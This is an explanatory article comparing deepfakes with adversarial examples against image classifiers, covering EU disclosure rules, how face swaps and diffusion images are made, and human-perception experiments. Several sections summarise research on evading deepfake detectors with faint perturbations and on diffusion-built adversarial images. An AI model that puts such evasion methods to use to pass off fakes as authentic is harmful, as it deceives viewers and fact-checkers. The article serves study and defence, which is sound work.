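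Whether something counts as a deepfake also depends on its audience. The Commission considers how the material would appear to the people likely to see it, including children and others who are more easily fooled, rather than to an average person. The same video can therefore be a deepfake on a public website but not in a setting where everyone expects special effects.

The comparison with adversarial examples is simplest if the definition of a deepfake leaves out intent. A deepfake is then synthetic media that resembles real people, things or events and would appear authentic to a person.

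### The duty to disclose

The AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools. An obviously satirical or artistic work can carry a more discreet notice so that the disclosure doesn't spoil it. Uses that the law authorises for investigating crimes are exempt.

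The companies that provide the generators have a separate duty to add marks that software can read. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*. A professional user can't rely on those marks to meet the disclosure duty, because viewers don't see them.

Disclosing that an image is a deepfake corrects a viewer's belief about where it came from, but doesn't change the image. A similar notice under an adversarial example would do little for a person looking at it, because they already recognize what it shows.

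### How a face swap is made

Suppose a forger wants to replace Carla's face with Anna's in a video. Gazis and colleagues describe the usual stages. The forger collects pictures of Anna in many poses and lighting conditions, and a program finds and aligns the faces. A model then learns to produce Anna's face and generates a new face for each frame of the video. Finally, the forger blends each new face into its frame, matches the colours and compresses the result.

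One common design for the model is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. The squeezing half is the encoder E, and the rebuilding half is the decoder D. For a face swap, both women share one encoder, but each has her own decoder. Training adjusts all three so that:

D_Anna(E(picture of Anna)) ≈ the same picture of Anna

D_Carla(E(picture of Carla)) ≈ the same picture of Carla

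Because the encoder has to serve both decoders, its numbers tend to describe what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the light. Each decoder learns what its own woman looks like. To make the swap, the forger encodes a frame of Carla and uses the wrong decoder on purpose:

swapped face = D_Anna(E(frame of Carla))

If Carla is smiling and looking to the left, the result should show Anna doing the same. Newer methods replace the two decoders with a general model that takes a description of any person's identity, so the forger doesn't have to train a new model for every pair of people. Liu and colleagues note that these methods still have trouble with extreme poses and with objects in front of the face.

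### How a diffusion image is made

A diffusion model can produce the whole scene, with no video of Carla to start from. It learns by removing noise from pictures. During training, a program takes a real picture x, draws random noise n of the same size and mixes them:

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

The number a is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives a noisier picture. The network estimates the noise n from the noisy picture, and training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real noise.

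If a pixel has the value 0.8 and a is 0.64, the square roots of a and 1 − a are 0.8 and 0.6. If the noise for this pixel is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.64 + 0.30 = 0.94. A network that estimates the noise correctly gets the original back, since (0.94 − 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.8. If it estimates 0.4 instead, it gets 0.875. One pixel isn't enough to work out how much of its value is noise, so the network has to use the rest of the picture, and in doing so it learns what real pictures usually look like.

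To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network estimates, and repeats this many times. If the training pictures had captions, the network can also use a written description to steer the result towards a particular scene.

A diffusion model has learned to turn noisy pictures back into real ones, so the images it makes from static usually look like photographs. The search for a nonsense image can start from the same kind of static, but a classifier's score guides it.

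### Can people tell?

Cole wrote in December 2017 that the first face swaps were believable at a glance but wouldn't fool anyone who looked closely, because the face sometimes slipped out of place. In January 2018 she quoted Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who expected careful viewers to keep spotting fakes for another year or two at most. Cole thought his forecast had proved wrong in less than two months, because some of the dozens of users she counted were already making very convincing videos.

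Recent reviews differ in emphasis on how easily people can spot deepfakes. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that face swaps often leave faint edges or inconsistent lighting, which trained observers can easily detect. In 2026, Gazis and colleagues argued that generators have become so realistic that looking plausible no longer shows that a picture is authentic. Both could be right. An expert who steps through a video frame by frame is more likely to spot a fake than somebody who sees a compressed copy on a phone, and compression hides many of the flaws. These are reviewers' judgements, which are weaker evidence than a test in which people sort real pictures from fakes.

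A test of how well people spot deepfakes needs real pictures as well as fakes, because a viewer who calls everything fake would catch every deepfake. A viewer who flags 70 of 100 fakes and 40 of 100 real photographs is right 130 times out of 200, or 65 percent. If only 10 of 1,000 pictures are fake, the same viewer would flag 7 of the fakes and 396 of the real photographs, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged pictures would be fake. Encouraging people to be more suspicious can lower that share further.

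Mistakes of this kind help anyone who wants to deny a genuine recording. Public figures benefit when they can plausibly dismiss real evidence as AI-generated, which Gazis and colleagues call the "liar's dividend." They also point out that people more readily accept a fake that fits their existing beliefs. A laboratory test with pictures of strangers might therefore overestimate how well people judge a damaging video of a politician they dislike.

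### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained an image generator by having it compete with a classifier. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The classifier, which they call the discriminator D, takes an image and gives the probability that it is a real one from the training set. Both depend on the same total:

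average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random lists z

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this total and the generator to lower it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that the word "adversarial" comes from this two-player game.

For any particular image, the best possible discriminator gives:

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

Here p_real and p_generated measure how common the image is among real and generated images. If it is three times as common among real images, the best answer is 0.75. When the generator produces each image exactly as often as it occurs among real images, the best answer is always 1/2, which is no better than guessing. Goodfellow and colleagues show that this is the only solution if the two models can be any functions. Actual networks only approximate this solution.

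Goodfellow also led the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method, so his work used the word "adversarial" in two senses in the same year. That method attacks a finished classifier, while in a generative adversarial network the generator and the discriminator both change their weights during training as they compete. The generator is the useful product, and someone who uses it to make a face isn't attacking any classifier.

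The mathematics overlaps. To improve the generator, backpropagation computes how the discriminator's output depends on the pixels, as an adversarial attack would, and then continues back to the generator's weights. If the discriminator never changed, the generator might learn to make images that fool only the discriminator. But the discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest images, so exploiting one of its quirks doesn't work for long, and the generator has to produce images that resemble the training set.

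The resemblance isn't perfect. *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), by the philosopher Buckner, describes the checkerboard patterns that gave away images from early versions of these generators. Researchers traced these patterns to how the networks' settings interacted with the data, and could then reduce them.

The diffusion training described above has no discriminator, so a deepfake made that way may not be adversarial in either sense of the word.

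### One face, three images

Suppose a company has a face recogniser, a classifier whose labels are the employees' names. Anna, Ben and Carla work there, and somebody makes three images.

For the first, an attacker takes a photograph of Anna and runs a targeted attack with "Ben" as the chosen label. The photograph looks unchanged, so people still see Anna, but the recogniser labels it "Ben". The printed glasses made by Sharif and colleagues caused the same sort of error with a visible pattern.

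To make the deepfake, a forger replaces Carla's face with Anna's in a photograph of Carla having lunch with a competitor. Colleagues who see the picture recognise Anna, although she was never at the lunch. If the swap is good, the recogniser should label it "Anna" too, since it works from the face.

The third image starts as random noise. A program changes the pixels until the recogniser labels the image "Anna" with high confidence, though people see only static.

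| | Altered photograph | Face swap | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | photograph of Anna | photograph of Carla | random noise |
| What changes | many pixels, each very slightly | the face | any pixel, by any amount |
| Recogniser's label | Ben | Anna | Anna |
| What people see | Anna | Anna | static |
| Who or what gets it wrong | the recogniser | people | the recogniser |
| Is there a right label? | yes, "Anna" | yes, "Anna" | no |
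| What the error is about | what the image shows | where the image came from | what the image shows |

Buckner describes adversarial attacks as those that change a machine's verdict but not a person's. The altered photograph fits this description, but the face swap doesn't, because it changes both verdicts. People and the recogniser would both have identified Carla before the swap, and they both identify Anna afterwards.

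The table describes people who look at the image. A guard who sees only the recogniser's log would wrongly conclude from the first image's entry that Ben had come in, and from the third's that Anna had. A classifier's error can mislead many people through the label, but looking at the picture would correct their mistake. Looking at the face swap is more likely to strengthen the false belief.

### Is "Anna" the wrong label for the face swap?

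Carla sat at the table, and most of the body in the picture is hers, so one could argue that "Carla" is the right label and that the recogniser has made a mistake after all.

Whether a classifier's label is correct depends on what the label is supposed to mean. It could name the person whose face the picture shows or the person who was in front of the camera. These are the same person in an ordinary photograph, so the labels in a training set don't distinguish the two meanings, but they are different people in a face swap. The adversarially altered photograph of Anna shows her face and was taken with her in front of the camera, so the label "Ben" is wrong under either meaning.

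A face recogniser is trained on faces, and people judge its answers by looking at faces, so the first reading is the natural one. On that reading, the recogniser has labelled the face swap correctly. If Anna wanted to find fakes of herself online, she would need a recogniser that labels them "Anna" rather than "Carla".

The harder case is when somebody treats the label as evidence that Anna was at the lunch. Suppose people submit 1,000 pictures as proof that she attended some event, and she was really there in 100 of them. The recogniser names her in 97 of those 100, and wrongly names her in 9 of the other 900, or 1 percent. Of the 106 pictures labelled "Anna", about 92 percent are correct, so the label is good evidence that she was there.

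Now suppose that 45 of the 900 are face swaps with Anna's face, and that the recogniser labels all 45 "Anna". There are about 54 false reports instead of 9, and only 64 percent of the pictures labelled "Anna" show a real event. The recogniser is as good at naming faces as before. One that never confused two faces would raise the figure only to 69 percent, because it would still label all 45 face swaps "Anna".

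With the deepfake, somebody mistakenly concluded "Anna was there" from "this picture shows Anna's face" without checking where the picture came from. Better labelling would hardly help, because the recogniser's labelling isn't at fault. Correct labelling would completely remove the error in the case of the altered photograph.

The claim that a face swap causes no labelling mistake holds only for a classifier that names what a picture shows. The designers of a system may instead choose labels that describe the world behind the picture. Suppose a bank's app outputs "Anna is in front of the camera now", and a thief feeds it a face-swapped video. That output is false, even though the video shows Anna's face.

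### Machines can be wrong about origins too

Fabricated records can fool programs as well as people, so whether a machine or a person is misled isn't enough to separate adversarial examples from deepfakes. Arthur and Schwartz use the term "synthetic evidence" for generated material that goes into an automated process, such as a fraud detector or a scientific data set, without anyone looking at it. This material has to match real data statistically, but it doesn't have to look convincing.

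They tested how easily someone could make such records with an ordinary image generator. They turned census records on income into pictures of 10 by 11 pixels, then generated new ones using the network from Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model, without changing the network's design. The fake records scored in the mid-80s on a standard software package that compares statistics such as the correlations between columns. But roughly 70 percent of the rows contained logical errors, such as negative capital gains. Placing related facts next to each other in the picture cut this to about 12 percent, and further rearrangement didn't help.

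A check of the columns could therefore accept records that a check of single rows would reject. The experiment shows that data nobody collected can pass an automated check, even when it wasn't made by slightly altering a genuine record. The experiment used one data set, though, and it doesn't show that a working fraud detector would have accepted the records.

The same thing can happen by accident. Arthur and Schwartz describe a public collection of synthetic chest X-rays, many of them labelled "no finding". In the original labelling scheme, this means only that none of 14 listed conditions is present. A researcher who takes it to mean "healthy" and adds the images to a training set trains a classifier on a claim that nobody established about a real patient.

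A deepfake detector labels images by origin, as either "authentic" or "generated or manipulated". Labelling a face swap "authentic" is therefore a misclassification, and a forger can cause it by adding a perturbation to the image.

A camera and a generator could in principle produce files with identical pixels, and no detector that uses only the pixels could tell them apart. The extreme case is the ideal generator in Goodfellow and colleagues' proof, where the best discriminator can only guess. Existing detectors can do better than guessing because existing generators leave traces, but only until those traces disappear.

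## Can one image be both a deepfake and an adversarial example?

An image can be both, because "deepfake" refers to how somebody made the image and whether people would take it for authentic, while "adversarial example" refers to whether a model gets it wrong. A forger who perturbs a generated portrait until a deepfake detector labels it "authentic" misleads both people and the detector with the same file.

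### The candidate who didn't exist

A 17-year-old student invented a candidate for the US Congress called Andrew Walz and gave him a website and a verified Twitter account. The profile picture came from a website that displays generated portraits of people who don't exist. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, ran the portrait through a leading detector, which rated it 87 percent fake. They then added a perturbation that people can't see, and the detector rated the result 99 percent real.

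The detector was strong for its time. Its training images came from a single generator, yet it also recognised images from ten others, even after compression or blurring. Carlini and Farid measured its performance by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real photograph. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

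This detector's AUC was about 0.96 on unaltered images. With white-box access, changes of at most one brightness step per pixel value brought it below 0.001, so the detector scored almost every altered fake as more authentic than the real photographs. Carlini and Farid also attacked it without any access, by making changes that fooled a weaker detector of their own, and the AUC still fell to 0.22.

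Fooling the detector took perturbations roughly ten times smaller than fooling an ImageNet classifier. One likely reason is that a good fake looks like a photograph, so a detector has to rely on faint traces, which a faint change can hide. Carlini and Farid found that the average perturbation formed a regular grid, which matched the blocks used in JPEG compression. They suspected, but hadn't confirmed, that the detector had learned a compression quirk of its training images.

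They could also make the detector label real photographs as fake, although this took larger changes. These photographs are not deepfakes, but the false labels could help someone dismiss genuine evidence.

The altered Walz portrait meets the small-change rule for adversarial examples, because a generator still made the picture, with or without a faint perturbation. It doesn't quite meet the middle definition, which requires a right answer that people can see. People can't tell by looking that a good fake was generated, so the right label has to come from a record of how the picture was made. Researchers still call such images adversarial examples, and the attacks use the same mathematics as other adversarial attacks.

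Carlini and Farid doubt that a forger would always need a perturbation. Ordinary resizing or recompression often reduced the share of fakes that the detector caught by more than ten percentage points. Even a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes misses enough for a forger who will settle for any convincing portrait. Carlini and Farid still think detectors are worth having because they make forgery harder, but warn that a detector that wrongly labels a fake as real may be worse than none.

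### Tests of detectors in 2026

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, attacked five published detectors, the newest from 2023. They trained all five on FaceForensics++, a collection of real faces and faces altered by four methods, and tested them on held-out images from it and on Celeb-DF-V2, a collection made with a different face-swapping method. Without an attack, the detectors' average AUC was 0.95 on FaceForensics++ and 0.80 on Celeb-DF-V2.

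The three attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and an attack designed for deepfake detectors, all with a budget of 9/255. In some tests the attacker worked on a model of the same design as the detector, and in others on a model of a different design. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the detectors got wrong, averaged over the three attacks. The last two columns are for detectors that had also trained on adversarial examples, made either with their own design only or with all five designs.

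| Test images and attacker's model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, own design | Adversarial training, all designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++, same design | 85.7 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| FaceForensics++, different design | 68.7 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Celeb-DF-V2, same design | 53.0 | 59.1 | 57.3 |
| Celeb-DF-V2, different design | 55.8 | 60.8 | 57.0 |

Projected gradient descent was the strongest attack. On FaceForensics++, it succeeded on 99.6 percent of images when the target detector had the same design as the one used to craft the attack, and on 89.8 percent when the design differed. The attack transferred far better than it did from ResNet-50 to other ImageNet networks, even though it was allowed smaller changes to each image. The five detectors were all trained on the same fakes, so they may rely on the same traces.

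Adversarial training worked well on FaceForensics++ and hardly affected performance on unaltered images. On Celeb-DF-V2, however, the detectors made slightly more errors under attack after adversarial training than before it. The Celeb-DF-V2 figures probably overstate the effect of the attacks, because they count every error, including those the detector would have made without an attack. But the Celeb-DF-V2 results are more relevant to practical use, because a detector used on the internet will constantly encounter fakes unlike those it was trained on.

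Social platforms also resize and compress images, and users take screenshots of them. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, simulated this processing and looked for perturbations that would survive it. They used real photographs from the STL-10 collection and images from Stable Diffusion. They changed only a strip across the top or bottom of each fake, where people often put captions on memes. The attacker had white-box access to the detector.

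Before the attack, the main detector had an accuracy of 97 percent and labelled 5.5 percent of the fakes "real". With a separate perturbation for each fake, it labelled 78 percent of them "real", and its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.705. A single perturbation reused on many images caused errors on about 35 percent of the fakes.

The attack clearly makes the detector less accurate, but how much less is uncertain. The paper reports 88.5 percent accuracy alongside the 78 percent error rate, but if half the test images are fakes, accuracy can't be above 61 percent. A second set of results, described as covering the same detector and kind of attack, gives an error rate of only 35.6 percent. The real photographs also came from one collection and the fakes from one generator, so the detector may have learned to tell those two sources apart rather than to recognise generated images in general.

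Gazis and colleagues recommend combining detectors with signed records of a file's origin, which don't depend on finding traces in the pixels.

### Adversarial examples without an original

A generated image can also make an ordinary classifier misidentify what it shows. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as any image that people can label and that the classifier labels differently. This definition doesn't require an original image. The small-change rule uses the original mainly to determine the right label, but when a generator makes a picture of a requested kind, the request can provide the label instead.

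Song and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network whose generator g takes a list of random numbers z and a label y, such as "3", and produces a picture of that kind. They then searched for a list z that minimises:

−log f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (distance of z from z₀ beyond a small allowance) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y))

Here f is the attacked classifier's confidence, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. The first term pushes the classifier towards t. The second keeps z near a random starting list z₀, because otherwise the search might keep finding the same picture. The third uses a second classifier c to keep the picture looking like a "3". The search changes the generator's input rather than individual pixels, so the result can differ from every existing image.

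The second classifier could be wrong too. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that its agreement doesn't guarantee that a picture looks realistic to people, so the method needs human checks. Song and colleagues showed each image to five people online and took the majority answer as the right label. Participants could also answer that an image wasn't legitimate or didn't belong to any class. On ordinary handwritten digits, 99.6 percent of the majority votes matched the known labels.

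One of the attacked classifiers came with a proof that changing each pixel value by up to 0.1 could make it mislabel at most 5.8 percent of digits. The search produced images that this classifier didn't label as the requested digit, and people confirmed that digit in 88.8 percent of them. The proof still holds, because it covers only small changes to existing images. For the digit 1, people confirmed only 57.3 percent, so without human checks, many of the generator's failures would have looked like classifier errors.

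One weakness of the attack is that its generator stays fixed while a defender can keep training the classifier. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that standard adversarial training quickly defended against this attack, but not against a generator that adapts to the classifier.

Diffusion models have since made such images much more detailed. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to make pictures meant to fool ImageNet classifiers. Suppose the right label is "burger" and the wrong one is "banana". The program starts from noise and removes it step by step, following the prompt "burger" with some influence from the prompt "banana and burger". The classifier's gradient also steers later steps towards "banana". The aim is a picture that people still call a burger but that has enough banana-like features to change the classifier's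 answer. Some other diffusion methods still start from an existing picture. Others, such as the one in *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025), take visual information from a reference image.

When Collins and colleagues used ResNet-50 to guide the process and chose wrong labels similar to the right ones, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.3 percent of the pictures. Eight other networks misclassified between 45 and 72 percent. Those eight networks misclassified only about 4 to 13 percent of photographs with small perturbations made using ResNet-50, and much of that error was already present on the unaltered photographs.

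In these results, the correct label is assumed to be the one in the prompt, and people didn't confirm it. This matters more here than in the work by Song and colleagues, because the method deliberately mixes in features of the wrong object. If a picture shows both a burger and a banana, "banana" isn't clearly a mistake. Results from an older diffusion method that Collins and colleagues tested also suggest that the prompt is an unreliable label. They describe the method's effect as little more than a small perturbation of a generated picture, yet other networks still disagreed with the prompt on 26 to 35 percent of its images. Some of those disagreements probably have nothing to do with the attack.

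### Would people take them for photographs?

An adversarial image made by a generator is a deepfake only if it also looks authentic. Song and colleagues paired each of their generated digits with a real one and asked people which was generated. People were right 77 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so many of the images didn't pass for real.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested edited photographs instead of wholly generated ones. They asked 346 people to rate real and adversarial images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". An attack passed if the average ratings of the real and adversarial images were reliably within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six attacks passed, including three that used diffusion models. However, the participants knew they were looking for modifications and had just practised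 spotting them, so they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through a news feed.

Fazlija and colleagues' definition requires an adversarial example to look unmodified. The middle definition doesn't, so an obviously recoloured image of a lizard still qualifies if people see a lizard and the classifier doesn't.

### Photographs that resist editing

People can make their photographs harder to turn into deepfakes by adding a faint perturbation before posting them. If someone later edits such a photograph with a diffusion model, the result looks unrealistic. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), the paper behind a tool called PhotoGuard, calls this "immunization".

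An editing model needs an internal description of a photograph before it can change it, much as a face-swapping program uses an encoder to describe each frame. The photograph's owner can protect it by adding a perturbation that distorts this description and so gives the model the wrong starting point. The protected photograph is still a genuine picture, so it isn't a deepfake. It isn't quite an adversarial example either, because an editing model doesn't choose a label that could be right or wrong, but the owner uses the same kind of small, calculated change as an attacker.

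The 2023 paper says that eliminating malicious editing altogether is in some sense impossible, and aims instead to make such editing harder. It also shows that the perturbations can prevent large diffusion models from making realistic edits.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that no existing protection method worked against newer, closed commercial editors. PhotoGuard and other popular methods require white-box access to the editing model and knowledge of the forger's prompt, and a photograph's owner normally has neither. *MIRAGE* instead proposes protection through "false moderation", which presumably means getting a service's own content filter to reject a harmless photograph. Such a photograph would be an adversarial example in the ordinary sense, because the filter is a classifier and would have misclassified it.

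Compression is another obstacle, because platforms process photographs after the owner has added the protection. In the attacks on detectors, Carlini and Farid's faintest perturbations disappeared when they saved the images as ordinary 8-bit files, but slightly larger ones survived JPEG compression. Budhkar and colleagues' perturbations survived simulated platform processing because the researchers had allowed for it in advance. A protective perturbation might survive in the same way, but these experiments didn't test one.

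The owner also has to act before the forger does. Carlini and Farid point out that a forger who acts second can look for weaknesses in a detector already in use, while a fact-checker can run newer detectors on old fakes. But the owner of a posted photograph can't update copies already online, so they keep their old perturbation when a new editing model comes out.

### One image, two errors

An image can therefore be both a deepfake and an adversarial example, but the two terms still describe different kinds of deception. Suppose a forger puts Anna's face into the photograph of Carla at lunch, then perturbs the result so that the company's face recogniser labels it "Ben". The picture is a deepfake, and it is also an adversarial example under the middle definition, because anyone who knows Anna can see that the right label is "Anna".

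Anna's colleagues identify the face correctly but wrongly believe she was at the lunch. The recogniser mislabels the face and has no label for where the picture came from. A more robust recogniser would correct the label but not her colleagues' belief, and a notice saying the picture is artificial would do the reverse.

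## Do people see what the classifier sees in these images?

The definitions of adversarial examples, nonsense images and deepfakes all depend on what people see. The researchers who first made adversarial examples and nonsense images mostly looked at the images and judged this for themselves. Since 2018, other researchers have run experiments to test what people see.

Researchers use these experiments to support three claims: that people can predict a classifier's wrong label, that adversarial perturbations slightly bias people's own choices, and that people make the same mistakes as classifiers. The evidence is good for the slight bias but weaker for the other two.

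### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. Participants then saw a picture that had fooled a classifier and picked the label they thought the machine had given. The picture stayed on screen until they answered. Most of the pictures came from attacks described above: the patterns and static that Nguyen and colleagues bred, the digits that Papernot and colleagues altered, and computer renderings of 3D objects made with Athalye and colleagues' method. Others were photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner.

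Zhou and Firestone reported that 81 to 98 percent of participants, depending on the experiment, agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed. The table gives both results.

| Pictures and answer options | People | Agreed above chance (percent of people) | Average agreement (percent of answers) | Chance (percent) |
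|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bred patterns, machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Bred patterns, machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Bred patterns, 48 labels | 161 | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Same, but asked "What is this?" | 174 | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Bred static, one of eight images to match a label | 167 | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits, any digit except the original | 164 | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
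| Photographs with noise in a corner, two labels | 195 | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| 3D objects, two labels | 368 | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Someone who guesses at random on 48 pictures will match the machine once on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would count about 45 percent of people guessing at random as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half the pictures.

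The count of people shows that the result didn't depend on a few unusually good guessers, but the average better measures how well people can predict the classifier. With 48 labels to choose from, people did nearly five times as well as chance but were still wrong nine times out of ten.

### What the guesses were based on

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour and simple shapes. One bred pattern, for example, contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". If the other options are random, "volcano" is an easy guess. They offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve, and did the same for ten patterns in all, with four labels each. A hundred people who saw the competing labels agreed with the machine 28.5 percent of the time, when chance was 25 percent. Another hundred, who saw random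 alternatives, agreed 49.8 percent of the time.

Agreement also depended on the choice of pictures. In the original data, people agreed strongly with the network on a few patterns, such as one that looks like a chain-link fence, but did no better than chance on 21 of the 48. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced ten patterns with the ones people had rated least like the same labels, agreement fell below chance. The network was more than 99 percent confident in its labels for both sets.

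They also made new static with a gradient method and asked 200 people to pick which of three images matched a label. The participants did no better than chance overall or on any single image. People had done better than chance on the static bred by Nguyen and colleagues. Zhou and Firestone noticed a small, often central "object" in that static when they inspected it very closely.

The comparison with a network's 99 percent confidence is a little unfair, though. Zhou and Firestone point out that softmax could turn people's answers into high confidence too. If 100 people split their votes 30, 24, 23 and 23 among four labels, applying softmax to the vote counts gives the winner a confidence of 99.6 percent. This argument applies only when the machine's label gets the most votes, which happened for only a quarter of the patterns in the 48-label experiment.

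Zhou and Firestone conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance between an attack's images and the chosen label if the noise is visible and the images still fool the classifier after changes such as rotation, and also fool other accurate classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People picked that label much more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. So the images had something in common with their labels, but not enough for people to pick the networks' label over competing ones.

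People can therefore often predict the machine's label if the picture contains something associated with it and the other options are clearly worse. They can't do this when the perturbation is faint. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone would see a gibbon in the altered panda image, even if asked to choose between two labels.

### "Looks like" and "looks to be"

A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Zhou and Firestone argue that image classifiers can't make this distinction, because they have to choose whichever label fits best. A golden, curved pattern looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so "bagel" is a sensible choice between the two, even though nobody would mistake the pattern for a real bagel.

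The participants also had to choose a label from a list. When Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" instead of asking for the machine's answer, average agreement hardly changed, from 10.1 to 10.0 percent. People who pick "bagel" may only mean that it is the closest label, so the result doesn't show that they recognised a bagel. A nonsense image can be unrecognisable even if people agree on which label it resembles.

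People's answers are easier to interpret if they can decline to choose a label. In the experiment designed for *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), people see ten labels and a "Cannot tell" button. Without the button, if 40 percent of people recognised a picture and the rest guessed at random, about 46 percent would choose the right label, and we couldn't separate the lucky guesses from recognition.

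The distinction explains why a classifier would choose the label "bagel", but not why it would assign that label such high confidence. If the resemblance is weak, the classifier could spread its confidence over several labels.

### Photographs seen for 63 milliseconds

People can guess a machine's answer without seeing the image any differently. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations affect people's own answers. They took ten networks, added a layer to some of them to imitate how human eyesight blurs away from the centre, and made targeted perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the common limit of 8, and the changes were visible.

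The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns. They then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The short viewing time made the task hard enough for small effects to show up.

Any noise might make people do worse, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps the amount of change the same but puts it in the wrong places. According to the analysis in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), the error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation the right way up (Cohen's d = 0.66, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation). The same kind of attack succeeded between 57 and 89 percent of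 the time against two networks that hadn't been used to make the perturbations.

In another test, which used slightly larger perturbations of 40 steps, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's label more than half the time in all three groups of photographs, so the perturbation did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

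Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, 50 people made errors on 13.5 percent of the adversarial images and 8.9 percent of the controls. Veerabadran's team suggests that such large perturbations may hide parts of the animal that people need to see, which could also explain some of the original effect.

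### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, with no time limit. Given enough time, people will recognize a photographed omelette despite any faint pattern on it. So the researchers showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both copies show the same omelette, so only the perturbations can affect the choice.

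They ran three versions of this experiment to rule out different explanations:

- In the first, 389 people compared two copies of a photograph, such as one of a cat, with one copy perturbed towards its correct label and the other away from it. The question makes sense, but the perturbation might work just by sharpening or blurring the animal.
- In the second, 396 people compared a copy perturbed towards a wrong label with one that had the mirror image of the same perturbation. The two perturbations match statistically, but one might still look more distorted than the other.
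- In the third, 389 people compared copies perturbed towards two different wrong labels, such as "cat" and "truck". The question alternated between the two labels, so someone who always picked the more distorted copy would be right only half the time.

On average, people followed the perturbation about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first version and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. In the third version, people followed perturbations of 2 brightness steps on 52 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance (Cohen's d = 0.18). A network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3 percent of trials.

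This is good evidence of a real but very small bias. When people classified single images instead of comparing pairs, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. The perturbation affects people's choice when the original photograph gives them no basis for choosing, but it rarely changes what they say the photograph shows. We also can't tell from these results whether the chosen copy looked different to people or whether they only leaned towards it when they had to choose.

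The type of network used for the perturbation made a larger difference. In another experiment, 396 people compared perturbations made with vision transformers and with convolutional networks, both at 16 steps. They more often judged the transformers' images to look like the chosen label (Cohen's d = 0.91). The transformers' perturbations also contained more edges. Parts of a convolutional network are laid out like the visual system, but transformers are not, so Veerabadran and colleagues think the shared sensitivity comes from patterns in natural images rather than from similarity between networks and brains.

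### Perturbations that change people's answers

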